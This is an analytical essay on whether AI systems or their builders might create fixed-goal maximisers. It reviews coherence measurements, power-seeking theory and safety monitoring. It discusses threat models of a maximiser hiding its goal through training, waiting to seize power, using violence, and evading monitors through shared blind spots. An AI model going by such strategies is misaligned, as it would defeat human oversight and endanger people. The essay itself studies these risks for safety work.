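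On the third route, somebody builds a maximiser because it is the easiest way to get a job done. Suppose a trading firm wants an AI system to manage its money. The firm knows its profit every evening, but a court may take years to decide whether a particular trade was legal, so it is much easier to train the system on profit than on legality. If the firm then puts the trained model in a loop that scores plans by predicted profit, it may have built a maximiser, even if nobody there has heard of expected utility.

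Finally, training might produce a maximiser that nobody intended. A network that has learned to solve mazes may have learned useful rules, such as which way to turn at a dead end, or it may have learned to search, trying out routes internally and taking the best. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who described this possibility in 2019, called the second kind of network a mesa-optimiser and warned that the goal of its search could differ from the one its designers had rewarded.

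Researchers have since trained systems that learned the wrong goal, such as the one that kept collecting keys it did not need. Its behaviour doesn't show whether it was searching for the best plan or following a habit. DragonGod pointed out that the most feared kind of mesa-optimiser would need to be extremely coherent. It hides its goal until people can no longer change it, so it would have to protect that goal throughout its training.

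The type of training probably matters. Another commenter on DragonGod's post argued that a network trained to predict text of every sort has a very broad task and little reason to acquire one narrow goal. The commenter expected reinforcement learning to produce narrower goals, because it rewards results and leaves the network more freedom in how to reach them. Developers use far more reinforcement learning now than in 2023, so measurements of recent models are more relevant to this route than anything available to the people in that thread.

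### Why somebody might build one anyway

DragonGod's argument was about what agents with malleable values would want. The commenter replied that “we just build whatever even if it's a very bad idea”. People have built plenty of things that most of those involved thought unwise. An argument that building a maximiser would be a disaster stops only the builders who hear it, believe it and are in a position to act on it.

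Competition makes this worse. Suppose two companies could each finish a powerful optimiser in a year, and proper testing would take another year. If only one company tests, the other's untested optimiser will be ready a year earlier. The careful company may cut its testing short in response, or skip testing altogether because it expects to be beaten. The least careful competitor can therefore rush the others, even if they would all prefer to go slowly.

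Competition gives developers a direct reason to reduce one kind of incoherence. A system that drifts from its goal halfway through a project is worth little to a customer, so companies train their systems to stay on task for longer. Some people make the stronger claim that competition rewards coherence itself, but customers pay for systems that reliably pursue whatever goal they are given, and a system that takes a new goal from each user has no single function that it maximises everywhere. Demand for persistence therefore improves abilities that a maximiser would use, but it doesn't require companies to build one.

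The participant with the clever trick also argued from history that humans will build more coherent successors before becoming coherent themselves. Most animals are adapted to their local environment and cannot build a civilisation. The first species that can will be only just capable of it, and will still have the biases that helped its ancestors survive. Humans might have become coherent first if brains had been more reliable, computers had been much harder to make, and evolution had had another million years or two. If the successors humans build are still not fully coherent, the ones those successors build may be.

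This argument gives a good answer to DragonGod, who asked someone else in the thread why evolution didn't produce creatures that maximise a simple function if doing so is best. On the participant's account, evolution produced builders, and the maximisers come later. Both sides would then expect to find no maximisers among animals, so their absence favours neither. The argument is weaker as a forecast. It compares two ways of becoming coherent, and making a successor is plausibly the quicker one for humans, but that doesn't mean anyone will use either. Each generation of successors would need its own reason to make the next one more coherent.

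### Why builders might prefer something else

Most customers want an agent with limited aims. Somebody who pays for a coding agent wants the code they asked for. An agent that cares only about the quality of that code is as useful to them as one that wants to improve all the world's software, and causes much less trouble. They will also want to limit what the agent can do, since one with access to a company's accounts could lose everything in them by mistake. Employers limit their staff for the same reason. A bank restricts how much money a new clerk can move, and to which accounts, even if the clerk is honest.

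Training a system to obey limits on its conduct is harder than training it to get results, as the trading firm found, but the extra cost may be affordable. One method would be to train a first system on profit alone, then train a second to copy it except where it breaks the rules. At worst, this might roughly double the cost of training, which is a lot of money but not enough to rule out the careful product. The method's weakness is that it requires building the first system, which is just the sort of system people were trying to avoid.

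The preference for limited agents is strong evidence about what companies will sell in the near future. It is weaker evidence about systems that companies use only for their own research, which no customer inspects. The preference will also weaken if people start to trust AI with broader decisions, or if a company starts to believe it is in a race where only finishing first matters. And an agent with narrow aims can still be a builder, like the delivery agent that trains a route planner.

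Explicit maximisation may also work less well than learned habits. In familiar work, where habits have had time to form, evaluating plans mostly adds delay. It can help more in unfamiliar situations, where habits mislead, but its forecasts are weakest there. The most successful design will probably be a mixture like AlphaZero, which relies mainly on learned judgement and adds some search. Whether the mixture counts as a maximiser depends on whether its builder gives the search one fixed goal or lets each user set a new one.

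Some builders will also hold back because they see the danger, as Salib expects AI systems to do. These considerations all concern what most builders would choose, but only one builder has to choose differently for a maximiser to exist. The number of builders therefore matters as much as their average caution.

### Counting the builders

If n builders each have an independent chance p of building a maximiser, the chance that at least one does is

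1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 50 builders has a 1 per cent chance of building a maximiser, the chance that at least one is built is about 39 per cent (1 − 0.99^50). If each builder's chance is only 0.1 per cent, the total falls to about 5 per cent. So a choice that is rare for each builder can be fairly likely for the group, and making every builder ten times more careful would help a great deal. These figures and those that follow are illustrations, since nobody knows how many capable builders there will be or how likely each is to go ahead.

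The formula assumes that one builder's choice tells you nothing about another's. Real builders read the same papers and copy each other's methods. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody publishes a technique that makes maximisers attractive, in which case each of the 50 builders has a 20 per cent chance of making one. Without the technique, nobody makes one. Each builder's overall chance is still 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 per cent, but the total is very different:

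| How the 50 builders' choices are related | Chance for each builder | Chance of at least one maximiser | Average number if there are any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 39% | 1.3 |
| All depend on one technique | 1% | 5% | 10 |
| All choose alike | 1% | 1% | 50 |

If the average chance that a builder makes a maximiser is fixed, similarity between builders makes it less likely that any maximiser appears, but means there will be more of them if any do. A widely shared technique may also raise that average, which would increase both the chance that a maximiser appears and the number expected.

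Shared caution works the same way. If all 50 builders rely on the same safety test, they will all stop when it gives a warning and all go ahead when it misses a problem. A frightening accident could also make every builder more careful at once, but if the accident is the creation of the first maximiser, that caution will come too late to prevent it.

Oversight matters more as time passes. Suppose the 1 per cent is the chance per builder per year. Over ten years, 50 independent builders would have a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one maximiser. If each builder has its own inspector, who independently stops nine attempts in ten, the chance is still 39 per cent. Suppose instead that a single authority oversees all the builders, with a 90 per cent chance of being designed well enough to stop every attempt and a 10 per cent chance of being useless. The ten-year chance of a maximiser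 is then only about 10 per cent. But if the authority is useless, a maximiser is almost certain, because nobody else is checking.

Two studies suggest that AI builders would have much in common. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that the preferences of larger language models are more alike than those of smaller ones, and suspect that this is because developers train them on overlapping data. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that 20 leading models from ten providers all have similar preferences about which questions and occupational tasks to take on. Fifty AI builders based on such models might therefore be closer to a handful of independent builders than to fifty.

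Copies of a single model are even more alike, but they can still act differently. If a flaw in training makes the model build a maximiser whenever it meets a certain situation, every copy in that situation will build one. If the model builds one only through random error, each run has an independent chance of that error. An error with a 1 in 1,000 chance per run would almost certainly happen at least once in 5,000 runs. It therefore matters whether AI systems fail consistently or at random, which researchers have begun to measure.

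### How orderly models' preferences are

The measurements are mainly relevant to the fourth route, because they show what ordinary training produces. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 language models on 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which it preferred, and repeated the question with the order reversed. A model may answer differently each time, so they recorded how often it chose each outcome and then looked for utilities that would explain the choices.

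In their statistical model, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the two averages into a probability. If the averages are 2 and 1 and each variance is 0.5, the gap is 1, and the language model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. If no set of utilities closely fits the observed choices, the language model has no consistent ranking.

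Larger models did better on every test of this kind. One test looked for circular preferences, like those of the traveller in the $50 loop. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but in the largest models the rate was below 1 per cent. Another test compared a model's utility for a gamble with the average utility of the possible results. The two are equal for an expected-utility maximiser, and the gap between them shrank as models grew. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which one painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

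Later work confirms part of this. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure on seven newer models and four topics, including animals and government policy. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used to fit them. *AI Revealed Preferences*, which studies choices between tasks, also finds fewer cycles and stronger preferences in more capable models.

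An orderly ranking is necessary for maximising a fixed function over states, but far from sufficient. A person can rank 500 outcomes consistently in a questionnaire without spending their life pursuing the top one. A maximiser's ranking would also have to govern its actions and stay the same across contexts and over time. The evidence on these further requirements is much weaker.

The replication with seven models also uses its fitted rankings in behavioural experiments, and reports a gap between the utilities and the behaviour. The tests with tasks do involve choices about what to do, but a preference for one kind of work over another concerns the model's own activity. It does not show that the model has preferences about the resulting state of the world.

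*Incoherent Values?* (2026) objects that anyone can fit a utility function to a fixed list of statements, and that the real test is whether the preferences carry over to new cases. It systematically varied the statements and found that models were less coherent than Mazeika and colleagues had suggested, and that a model's reasoning mattered more than its size. One widely discussed result was that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries far above lives in others. When another critic reworded the questions behind it, the differences became much smaller.

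Mikaelson (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested eight models on trade-offs that concern an AI system directly, such as losing computing power, facing deletion or gaining leisure time. Of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off type, Mikaelson detected no trade-off in 26 and found meaningfully coherent preferences in only five. We would most expect an agent with its own goals to have firm views on these matters, so the result is evidence against such goals having produced the orderly answers.

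Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, as human answers tend to, and the fit improved in more capable models. Suppose an agent divides the value of money by 1 + t, where t is the delay in months. It prefers $100 now to $150 next month, because the later sum is worth only 150 ÷ 2 = 75. If both sums are delayed by a further year, they are worth 100 ÷ 13 = 7.7 and 150 ÷ 14 = 10.7, so the agent prefers the $150. Once the year has passed, it will prefer the $100 again. An agent that applies the same curve whenever it chooses therefore does not have one fixed ranking.

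Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models were more opposed to futures in which their own preferences had changed. If those answers reflect lasting preferences, such models would refuse DragonGod's pill. But the test did not cover what a model would be willing to build.

Designers increasingly use a language model to estimate how much a person would pay for various things, derive a utility function from the estimates, and let an agent act on it. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such estimates are consistent. For example, if the estimates are $30 for one item and $20 for another, the estimate for exchanging the second for the first should be $10. The estimates were so inconsistent that no single utility function could represent them faithfully. A designer could still build a maximiser using the closest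 function. It would have a fixed goal, but that goal would be a poor match for what the person wanted.

### Whether models fail consistently

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached the question from the other side, by looking at mistakes. If a model that fails is competently pursuing the wrong goal, it should fail in the same way each time. They therefore gave models the same question at least 30 times in most of their experiments, and divided the error into two parts:

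error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance. A model that outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half averages 10, so it has no bias and a variance of 16. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance, even when they compared long and short attempts at the same question. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the results on the hardest were quite noisy. They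 concluded that future failures would more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

In one experiment that bears closely on the question about maximisers, they trained small networks to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, one step at a time. A network that imitated the program perfectly would be a simple optimiser with a fixed goal. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster. The networks learned where the bottom was sooner than they learned to head for it consistently. This suggests that a network doesn't easily become a reliable optimiser by imitation. Reinforcement learning, which would reward a network for reaching the bottom, might give a different result.

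The paper's idea goes back to an essay by one of its authors. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) asked volunteers with research training in neuroscience or machine learning to rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Five ranked them by intelligence and six by coherence, and the more intelligent entities tended to be ranked as less coherent. (A commenter cited this survey to DragonGod.) The coherence question asked how well an entity's behaviour could be explained as optimising “a single fixed utility function”, so its wording is the closest of these measures to DragonGod's definition. But the survey recorded opinions, and the volunteers disagreed widely about coherence. The question also asked whether the entity was a mess of self-undermining behaviour, which is a different criterion, since a person who manages many unrelated interests well does badly on the first but well on the second.

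Sohl-Dickstein admitted that a more intelligent entity might get more done even if it was less coherent. He suggested that an entity's effective power is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. An entity with a capability of 1,000 that applies a fifth of it coherently would then have an effective power of 200, compared with 50 for an entity with a capability of 100 that applies half.

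The 2026 paper met strong objections. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that the measure has little to do with what people usually mean by coherence. A model that was almost never wrong, and whose few errors were random, would score close to 1, while a program that gave the same wrong answer to everything would score 0. A commenter added that the best strategy in many games is to choose at random, so a perfect player could look incoherent. The post also points out that larger Gemma 3 models made more consistent errors on four of five groups of questions. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* contends that an explanation unrelated to the models tested would also fit the results. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* contends that the single figure combines failures with different causes.

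One of the paper's authors replied that "coherence" had been a confusing name for their measure of how consistent errors are from one attempt to the next. The author also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence".

The results make it somewhat less likely that today's training is producing maximisers by accident. As a defender of the paper pointed out in the discussion, if training first produced a powerful general ability to achieve things, and only loosely fixed what the system would try to achieve, its failures should mostly be consistent, because it would be good at getting the wrong thing. Failures that vary from one attempt to the next are some evidence against this. But the results come from models of 2025 and earlier, on tasks with known right answers. The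 critics are right that nobody can extrapolate from these models to far more capable ones, and that a high score does not make a system safe.

These results also affect how the number of copies changes the chance that one of them builds a maximiser. If a model's failures are mostly random, its copies fail more independently, and at least one of a great many runs will probably start on something it shouldn't. But building a capable maximiser takes a long series of steps, and the models were least consistent over long series, so a random failure is much less likely to finish the project than to start it.

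None of this protects people much from somebody who sets out to build a maximiser. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging a model's answers over E attempts divides the variance by E, so 16 attempts cut it to a sixteenth. They note that this is rarely possible for actions in the world, because one usually can't undo an action and try again. But a plan-evaluation loop can average its forecasts before it acts. A builder could therefore make a fairly consistent optimiser from a quite inconsistent model if the model's errors were random and the builder was willing to run the extra attempts.

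## What this means for AI risk

If somebody builds a maximiser, it endangers people only if several further things are true. The full argument has five premises:

1. Some agent can build a capable maximiser.
2. Some agent does build one.
3. The maximiser's goal is not one that people would accept.
4. It gains enough power to act on that goal.
5. Nobody stops it.

Building a maximiser for the open world looks possible in principle, but nobody is known to have done it, and it is uncertain whether anyone will. The builder would find it hard to specify everything it cared about, let alone everything other people care about, so there is a serious possibility that the maximiser would have a bad goal. The risk would then depend on how much power the maximiser would seek and whether anyone could keep it from getting that much.

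### Why a fixed goal gives a machine reason to seek power

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates the standard view with Stuart Russell's phrase "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to survive. Money, information and computing power are also useful for many purposes, so agents with very different final goals may all try to get them. Writers on AI call this instrumental convergence.

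In the discussion under *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, the participant whom DragonGod asked about the pill argued that if an agent has plenty of information and can run commands on a computer, some action maximises the expected number of paperclips, and that this action typically involves the agent improving itself and taking over the world. This is plausible for an ideal planner, but a bounded optimiser can choose only among the plans it finds, and the best of those may be to run a paperclip factory well.

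Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Many intelligent agents would pursue power.
- Many would pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad argues that nobody has established the claim about humanity losing control. He gives the example that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, an agent with several values may refuse to sacrifice most of them for one.

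This is a good reply to people who expect every capable agent to seize power, but it offers little reassurance about an optimiser that someone builds. Fairness would not restrain a machine whose utility function counts only trees. A builder who would never rob a bank might still make a machine that would, if they left the law out of its utility function.

Thorstad also doubts that AI systems will have goals as bad as that. He discusses Russell's example of a system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to speed up its trials. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and explained that its aim would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. A model's answer is weak evidence about how it would act, but this one suggests that GPT-4o understood the instruction better than the machine in the story. Thorstad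 accepts, however, that goals could go badly wrong if people had to write them into a machine as simple formulas. Someone who builds a plan-evaluation loop may write its goal this way, unless they let a language model score the plans and accept that the goal will be less reliably fixed.

### What the theorems about power show

Some researchers have tried to prove that seeking power is the best strategy for most goals. Thorstad examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who compare different ways of assigning rewards to the states an agent can reach. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down for ever or enter a room and choose between two states there. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three states in six ways. Four of them put the 3 in the room, so staying on is best under most assignments. If the room had nine states and all ten rewards were different,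 staying on would be best under nine assignments in ten.

Thorstad replies with an example he calls Dreamland, which replaces shutdown with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 18 states and the room has two, the same method of counting favours Dreamland nine times out of ten. If the counting is a good guide to behaviour, people can remove the danger by offering AI systems a Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, we can't learn much about shutdown from the counting either.

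Thorstad's objection is convincing, but a builder doesn't choose a goal at random. Land, water and machinery help the tree-counting machine grow trees, and shutting down does not, so it has a reason to seek power whether or not most other goals would give it one.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more limited version of instrumental convergence. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which is doubtful for AI systems in general but true of a built maximiser by definition. On his account, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probability distributions over outcomes. No maximiser does worse by choosing a position that offers everything another position offers and more.

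Most real choices involve trade-offs, though. Imagine ten possible outcomes and an agent that has to choose between two kinds of influence. It can rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or it can raise the chance of one outcome to 25 per cent and leave the other nine with a twelfth each. The table gives the expected utility of each option for two maximisers:

| | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 25 per cent |
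|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection against the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Tarsney generalises this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what maximisers will choose if we know nothing about their goals.

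Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception. No maximiser can do better, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that a maximiser with a good chance of getting it will usually have reason to seek it, unless its prospects are already very good or trying would mean giving up too much. Where no agent has a realistic chance of such power and seeking it is risky, instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what an agent will do.

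How much power a maximiser seeks therefore depends partly on whether others can stop it. Suppose the tree-counting machine can expect 30 per cent of the best possible result if it cooperates with people, all of it if it takes over, and none if it tries to take over and fails. It will try if its chance of success is above 30 per cent. If cooperation offered 95 per cent, it would try only if its chance were above 95 per cent. But people are unlikely to offer that much to a machine that maximises the number of trees, because they want most of the land for other things. They would have to rely mainly on keeping its chance of success low, though a machine that expected its chances to improve could wait.

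### Whether other strong systems could contain it

A maximiser that arrives late, when other AI systems are already strong, would start with a small share of the world's resources. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* describes an argument by Jessica Taylor that this share might never grow. Suppose an AI with unacceptable goals controls 1 per cent of resources and humans control the other 99 per cent. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with 1 per cent. If each group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, each should end up with as much as the AI, so humanity keeps 99 per cent.

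The argument assumes that for any strategy the AI uses, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous one that works equally well. Christiano has in mind flexible influence, which people can use for many purposes. Agents with malleable values need exactly this kind of influence, since they don't yet know what they will want. AI systems with malleable values could also work for the 99 groups, provided that they served the people they worked for.

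A small difference in speed can undermine the symmetry. If the machine starts with 1 per cent of all resources and doubles them every year, as everyone else does, its share stays at 1 per cent. If it doubles them every six months while everyone else still takes a year, it will have more than everyone else combined within seven years. Whether it gets that far ahead depends largely on how quickly others can copy whatever makes it faster.

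A machine with a fixed goal can reinvest everything it gains, an advantage that others may not want to copy. Suppose the machine starts with 1 per cent of all resources and grows its share by 10 per cent a year, while people and their AI systems grow theirs by only 6 per cent because they spend some of the gains on other things they value. The machine would need about 124 years to catch up, which would give the others a long time to respond. Single-mindedness alone is therefore a slow route to dominance. The machine would be much more dangerous if it also had better technology or used methods that others refused to use.

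Violence is one such method. A machine that needs only metal and electricity could release a disease that harms people but not itself, and people could not usefully do the same. The machine might also hide until it was ready, and then the other 99 per cent would not know that they had an opponent. These asymmetries seriously weaken any argument that depends only on shares of resources.

Whether the maximiser has a head start also matters. The participant who expected somebody to find a clever trick compared the situation to a rocket launch that people get only one attempt at. On this view, anyone who waits until a maximiser exists before trying to align it will be too late, because it will already have a decisive advantage. That would follow if the maximiser could improve itself very quickly and nobody else could keep up. The participant expects self-improvement that fast, but gives no measurements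 to support it.

*Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, by contrast, predicts that superhuman abilities will arrive unevenly and that many developers and countries will deploy AI at the same time, so people might recognise only afterwards that AI had reached a human level. A maximiser that appeared in that world would have strong competitors from the start. The essay also argues that humanity can survive a superintelligence with bad goals. It compares the problem to North Korea, whose leader it calls one of the most “misaligned” people who ever lived. North Korea probably has more than 50 nuclear bombs, yet other countries have so far survived.

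The comparison with North Korea supports the idea that hostile powers need not destroy everyone, but North Korea is a favourable case. Other countries know it exists and are much stronger. Its leader presumably wants to stay alive, and he cannot copy himself thousands of times. A maximiser might differ in each of these ways.

AI systems with malleable values could contain a maximiser only if they noticed it, were strong enough to stop it, and wanted to. If most of them were copies of a few models, one trick might fool nearly all of them. The maximiser could also offer to help them with their own aims if they let it act freely elsewhere. And they might contain it for their own sake without protecting people, for instance if they had already taken control themselves. So other strong AI systems make a late maximiser less dangerous only if they are reasonably safe themselves.

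### Three views of what matters

DragonGod thinks we can infer almost nothing about the intelligent systems we will meet from the possibility of maximisers. In *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, DragonGod concluded from this that most safety work designed for strongly coherent agents, including work on decision theory, would be useless because powerful systems would be of a different type.

The participant with the clever trick held nearly the opposite view, that an AI that killed everyone would be a maximiser and so would an AI that saved everyone. The participant said these were separate claims and the first was easier to give up. DragonGod rejected the idea that one AI would have to save everybody, and did not share the "pivotal act" framing, in which a single decisive step removes the danger.

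The commenter who first raised the possibility of building a maximiser took a position between these two. They expected the world to settle eventually into strong optimisation, and thought humanity's fate would remain open until then. They wanted people to align weakly coherent AI systems. Characters run by language models were the obvious candidates, and the commenter had much less hope for other kinds of AI.

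DragonGod may well be right about most of the systems people will meet, but a few exceptions could matter more than all the rest. A city isn't safe from bombs just because most people don't make them. So it is too early to dismiss research on maximisers.

The participant's view requires one AI to become dominant, so that the outcome depends on whether its goal is good. Many systems that restrained each other might also keep people safe. The commenter's advice is easier to defend because it directs effort at systems that people can already study and change. However, the commenter does not show that strong optimisation is the inevitable end state. Agents that valued their own freedom to change might find a stable way to stop anyone from building a maximiser.

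### Danger without a maximiser

A system can do great harm without having one fixed goal. People have wiped out many species without wanting to, often by clearing land for farms. Their values changed and conflicted, but they had far more power than the animals. A capable AI system could do the same kind of damage to people while pursuing one project this year and a different one the next.

DragonGod wrote that instrumental convergence might still appear in systems that are not strongly coherent, though perhaps in a very different form. Some arguments for AI risk are also not explicitly about maximisers. Thorstad sets out one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who argues that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. Carlsmith also argues that safe agents will be much harder to make than unsafe ones that still look attractive, and that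 some of the unsafe agents will seek power over people and eventually leave humanity with none, which would be a catastrophe.

None of Carlsmith's premises mentions a fixed utility function, although Thorstad points out that many arguments that AI agents will seek power treat them as if they had one. His point about the bank robbery also fully applies here, because an agent with many values may value human welfare. The point is less helpful when an agent harms people by mistake, or when a person tells it to.

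Nielsen (2025) argues that the basic danger of superintelligence is the power it would give to whoever can use it, including by making dangerous technologies easier to create. On this view, the danger doesn't depend on a rogue system escaping, because a perfectly obedient one could help somebody make a weapon. Nielsen thinks many people find rogue AI implausible and wrongly conclude there is no risk of extinction. That warning also applies to anyone who stops worrying about AI because maximisers seem unlikely.

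Hägele and colleagues, who expect AI failures to look more like industrial accidents, also treat how dangerous an AI is as a separate question from how coherent it is. An accident in a system that runs a power grid could be very serious even if it didn't result from any goal. But a maximiser would look for ways around whatever people did in response, which an accident doesn't do.

The possibility of building maximisers therefore adds to a case that already has other support. Suppose the chance of catastrophe from everything else is 10 per cent, and maximisers add an independent 5 per cent chance. The total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5 per cent. Someone who became certain that nobody would ever build a maximiser should lower their estimate to 10 per cent, not to zero. If the other dangers were 40 per cent, maximisers would raise the total only to 43 per cent. These numbers are invented, but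 for anyone who already thinks the other dangers are large, resolving the dispute about maximisers would change the total less than its prominence suggests.

The possibility that AI systems build separate maximisers matters more for what people must do to be safe. If an AI system has many decent values, Thorstad's argument gives some reason to trust it with power. But that system may build another with none of those values, so good behaviour by one generation of AI systems does not guarantee good behaviour by the next.

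### Fixed-goal optimisers as infrastructure

Maximisers need not threaten people whose values change. The commenter who compared strong optimisers to laws of nature imagined them using physical resources efficiently to keep a great many separate societies running. Each society's own laws would determine how far the optimisers could go to prevent disasters and how else they could intervene. The people in these societies would not need to be especially good at optimising.

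A smaller-scale example is a valley where a machine keeps the river from flooding and stops anyone from making a plague. It doesn't control what the farmers grow, whom they marry or which songs they like. Their grandchildren may live quite differently, but the machine will still do the same job.

A machine like this would need a goal that left people alone as well as protecting them. If its goal were to make disasters as unlikely as possible, it would have reason to ban chemistry lessons, since some students might learn to make poisons. Its designers could tell it to keep the chance of disaster below one in a million a year, but they would still have to say which methods were unacceptable. If its goal referred to what people came to value, they would also have to stop it from changing people's values to ones that were easier to satisfy.

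The designers would have to get all this right before they gave the machine great power, because they couldn't revise a fixed goal later. To prevent every disaster, the machine might need enough power to overrule everyone in the valley. Instrumental convergence applies to helpful goals too, so the machine might resist anyone who tried to correct its laws. And people would first have to agree on those laws, including what should happen when one society threatened another.

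The laws of a country are a more cautious model. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues that AI systems should follow detailed rules that people write and can revise, and should interpret unclear rules as an ordinary jury might. It acknowledges a drawback, which is that an AI that followed its orders would not do what Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, when the Soviet officer judged that a warning of American missiles was false. But people could still change the rules after a mistake. Maximisers that ran only flood barriers or delivery routes under rules like these could give people some of the benefits of the commenter's scheme without risking everything.

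The commenter presented the more ambitious scheme as a moral argument about what would be good to build. No one has yet shown how to make a powerful maximiser that meets the scheme's conditions.

### What changes for safety work

If agents with malleable values may build maximisers, people need to know what an AI system makes as well as test the system's own goals. A company could record every model its AI agents train and the goal each was trained on, and test the new models before they run for long periods. It could also limit how much computing power an agent may use for training without a person's approval. If malleable agents would never build maximisers, these measures would still catch other faults but be less urgent.

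Detection suits this problem well because building a capable maximiser takes many steps. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* favours detection over prevention for the most dangerous uses of AI, since somebody who wants a harmful answer needs to succeed only once but must avoid detection every time. If a secret project takes 100 steps and monitors have an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing each one, they will notice the project 99.4 per cent of the time. But they may miss every step if the project exploits a blind spot they all share. Training can make this worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that punishing a system whenever people see it seeking power could teach it to do so where they are not looking.

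The order of work also matters if AI systems will be the builders. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* doubts that developers will get a pause between creating an AI that can do expert safety research and deploying powerful agents widely, so it recommends that they always devote a fixed and sufficiently large share of their computing power to safety research, monitoring and other protections. This is sensible even if nobody ever builds a maximiser, but it matters more if AI systems could start building one before people have finished checking those systems.

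Theoretical work on maximisers keeps some of its value too, contrary to what DragonGod expected. A builder that wants a machine to keep to its purpose needs to understand how fixed goals behave, and so does anyone who wants to contain that machine. If the builders are AI systems, people may have to teach them this, or at least teach them to recognise when they don't understand it.

Much other safety work is worth doing whoever is right about maximisers. Hägele and colleagues think their results make it relatively more important to study how developers specify goals and how systems exploit mistakes in their rewards. Both matter for a maximiser too, because it would pursue a badly specified goal more effectively than other systems. Nielsen's concern about dangerous technologies is a reason to protect against people who misuse AI. Nielsen also thinks that much alignment work speeds up the development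 of dangerous capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to them. That criticism applies equally to attempts to build a safe maximiser and attempts to make a language model more useful.

Another participant in the discussion under *Contra "Strong Coherence"* described a choice that designers may also face. The closest thing to a safe AI that people know how to make might not be coherent. Designers could build it and hope it stays safe as it makes itself more coherent, or they could build a system that is coherent from the start but further from what they want. The participant considered the first option risky and the second worse. That seems right as long as people can still correct the less coherent system, but they would have to monitor any systems it builds as closely as changes to the system itself.
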